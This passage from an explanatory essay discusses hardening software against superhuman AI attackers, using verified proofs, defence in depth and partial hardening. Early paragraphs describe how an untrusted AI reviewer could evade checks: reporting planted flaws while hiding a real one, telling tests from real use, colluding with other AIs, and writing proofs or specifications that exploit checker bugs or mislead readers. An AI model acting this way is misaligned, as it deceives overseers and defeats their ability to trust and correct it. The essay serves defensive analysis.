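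Code offers a more objective test, since the owner can plant known flaws and see whether the AI reports them. But if the AI deliberately hides one flaw in a thousand, chosen at random, a test with 50 planted flaws has a 95% chance of missing the deception. A cleverer AI would report every planted flaw and hide only a real one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

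A second AI reviewer helps if the two have different weaknesses and different aims. But companies train their models with similar methods and data, so both might miss the same flaw. They might also cooperate with each other. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably coordinate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and expose the others. Nobody has evidence from systems that capable, so defenders would be unwise to count on either outcome.

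Proof is the most promising way to use an untrusted AI, because a checker can test each step regardless of who wrote it. Thane Ruthenis objected in the same discussion that a superintelligence would design its proofs to exploit bugs in the checker, or flaws in human minds that make people misunderstand what a tool does. The false proofs that Lean accepted a year later showed that the danger from checker bugs is real. Human misunderstanding is harder to fix, because people still have to read the specification, and an AI that drafts it could word it so that it looks right when it is wrong.

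People could still use an untrustworthy AI to harden software, but there is a limit to how much of the work they can safely hand over. They might accept its proof of a one-sentence rule about who may read a file, but they should be much more cautious about a 5,000-line specification it wrote or a compiler only it understands. Older, weaker models that people have more reason to trust could do part of the checking, though more slowly.

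### Finishing before the attacker arrives

Verified foundations help only if they are ready in time. Peterson and colleagues thought defenders could reach the necessary standard well before AGI, but did not expect them to do so by default. The world had already built a multi-trillion-dollar software industry on weak foundations, and small projects could get away with poor security because attackers preferred larger targets. Peterson and colleagues expected organisations to respond to a disaster by spending even more on familiar methods that don't work, because an emergency is a bad time to try something unusual.

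One proposal is a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows inside the existing one until it is widespread enough to replace it. Personal computers replaced mainframes this way. Similarly, some building codes require owners to strengthen buildings against earthquakes when they renovate for other reasons, so that a city doesn't have to be rebuilt all at once. Android follows the same principle by using memory-safe languages for new code.

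They also saw hope in cryptocurrencies, where anyone who finds a flaw can steal money immediately, so insecure systems should fail early. Their main example, the DAO, shows the limits of this. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. It passed an initial code review, but attackers then used a flaw in it to take about $60 million. Ethereum itself had worked as designed, but its developers changed its history to undo the theft. A hospital could not undo a leak of patient records this way.

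Competition adds to the delay. In MIRI's second dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that any fast way to write software carefully can be turned into an even faster way to write it carelessly, so careful companies will always reach the market later. Google's experience with Android is partial evidence against this, because programmers spent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes. But this evidence covers only one class of flaw, and nobody has reported that writing full proofs is faster than leaving them out.

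Hardening that comes late may also fail to remove an attacker who is already inside. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the new, safer version of a program can add a backdoor to that version. The defender then has to rebuild using machines the attacker never reached, and may not know which those are.

### Does every system have to hold?

The answer depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that needs computing power or money can use almost any weak system. If defenders perfectly harden 99% of ten million servers, it can still use the other 100,000. An attacker who wants to control one particular power station has to get past that station's defences, and weak servers elsewhere are useful mainly as places to work from.

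The attacker's odds also depend on whether it needs one success or many. Suppose 100 laboratories each hold the same dangerous file, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each one. The attacker has a 63% chance of getting the file. Now suppose an attacker has to disable 20 power grids at once, with a 90% chance of success against each. The chance of disabling all 20 is only 12%. Both figures hold only if the targets fail independently. If all 20 grids use the same control software, one flaw may be enough to disable them all.

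Concentrating on a few critical systems makes sense when defenders can identify them, but those systems depend on others. A water plant may rely on a supplier's update server, a company that manages its logins, and the laptops of its maintenance staff, and an attacker can get in through any of these.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recommends limiting how far critical functions are exposed to hostile networks, instead of assuming that operators can protect them there. At the water plant, a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose would stay safe even if an attacker controlled every computer. The pump's size is a hard barrier that doesn't require a proof about the software. Many critical functions have no such simple limit. A hospital, for instance, must be able to give some patients doses that would kill others.

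Defending a few critical systems may also not be enough to win a wider conflict. Kokotajlo argues that France could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots. Secure software removes one of the attacker's easiest routes, but defenders still need other ways to block the rest.

### Is partial hardening worth anything?

People who worry about superhuman attackers disagree about how much partial hardening helps. Some think hardening achieves little until it is nearly perfect, because such an attacker can find very subtle bugs and will target whichever system nobody has hardened. Others reply that modern systems have layers, so breaking one program no longer gives an attacker the whole machine. For example, SELinux can restrict a Linux program even after an attacker has gained administrator privileges.

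Part of the disagreement comes from using "defence in depth" for two kinds of layer. Some layers only slow an attacker down. Others are meant to be hard barriers, each able to stop the attacker alone if another has a flaw, and at least one of them has to hold. SELinux is part of the Linux kernel, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel defeats SELinux too. And if the attacker only wants the database, breaking into the database program is enough, even if the rest of the machine stays safe.

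Yudkowsky thinks a system needs one main defence that is supposed to be unbreakable, with others behind it as a precaution. He compares a series of weak defences to twenty amateur codes applied one after another, which an intern at the National Security Agency would break in an afternoon.

He also suggests thinking of partial progress as multiplying the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. He imagines a badly run project with odds of a million to one against being secure. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, which is still almost no chance. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. The table extends his example by applying the fivefold improvement repeatedly.

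| Fivefold improvements | Chance that the system is secure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 9 | 66% |

The last three improvements would achieve nothing without the first six, even though the first six look useless and the last three seem to provide all the protection. Both sides are therefore partly right, because partial hardening may barely slow a superhuman attacker today and still be necessary for a system that will withstand one later. If the work stops after five improvements, or the attacker arrives then, most of the effort will have helped only against weaker attackers. That would still be useful, because the first dangerous AI systems may be only slightly better than people.

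Partial hardening could also discourage an attack. Buterin points out that an AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it if an attack partly failed, so defences that would probably spoil part of the attack may be enough to deter the AI. This works only if the attacker is unsure of the result. It can rehearse on its own copy of open-source software until the attack works every time, but not as well against a service whose code it has never seen or equipment that engineers have adapted by hand. Imperfect defences are therefore most likely to deter it in those last two cases.
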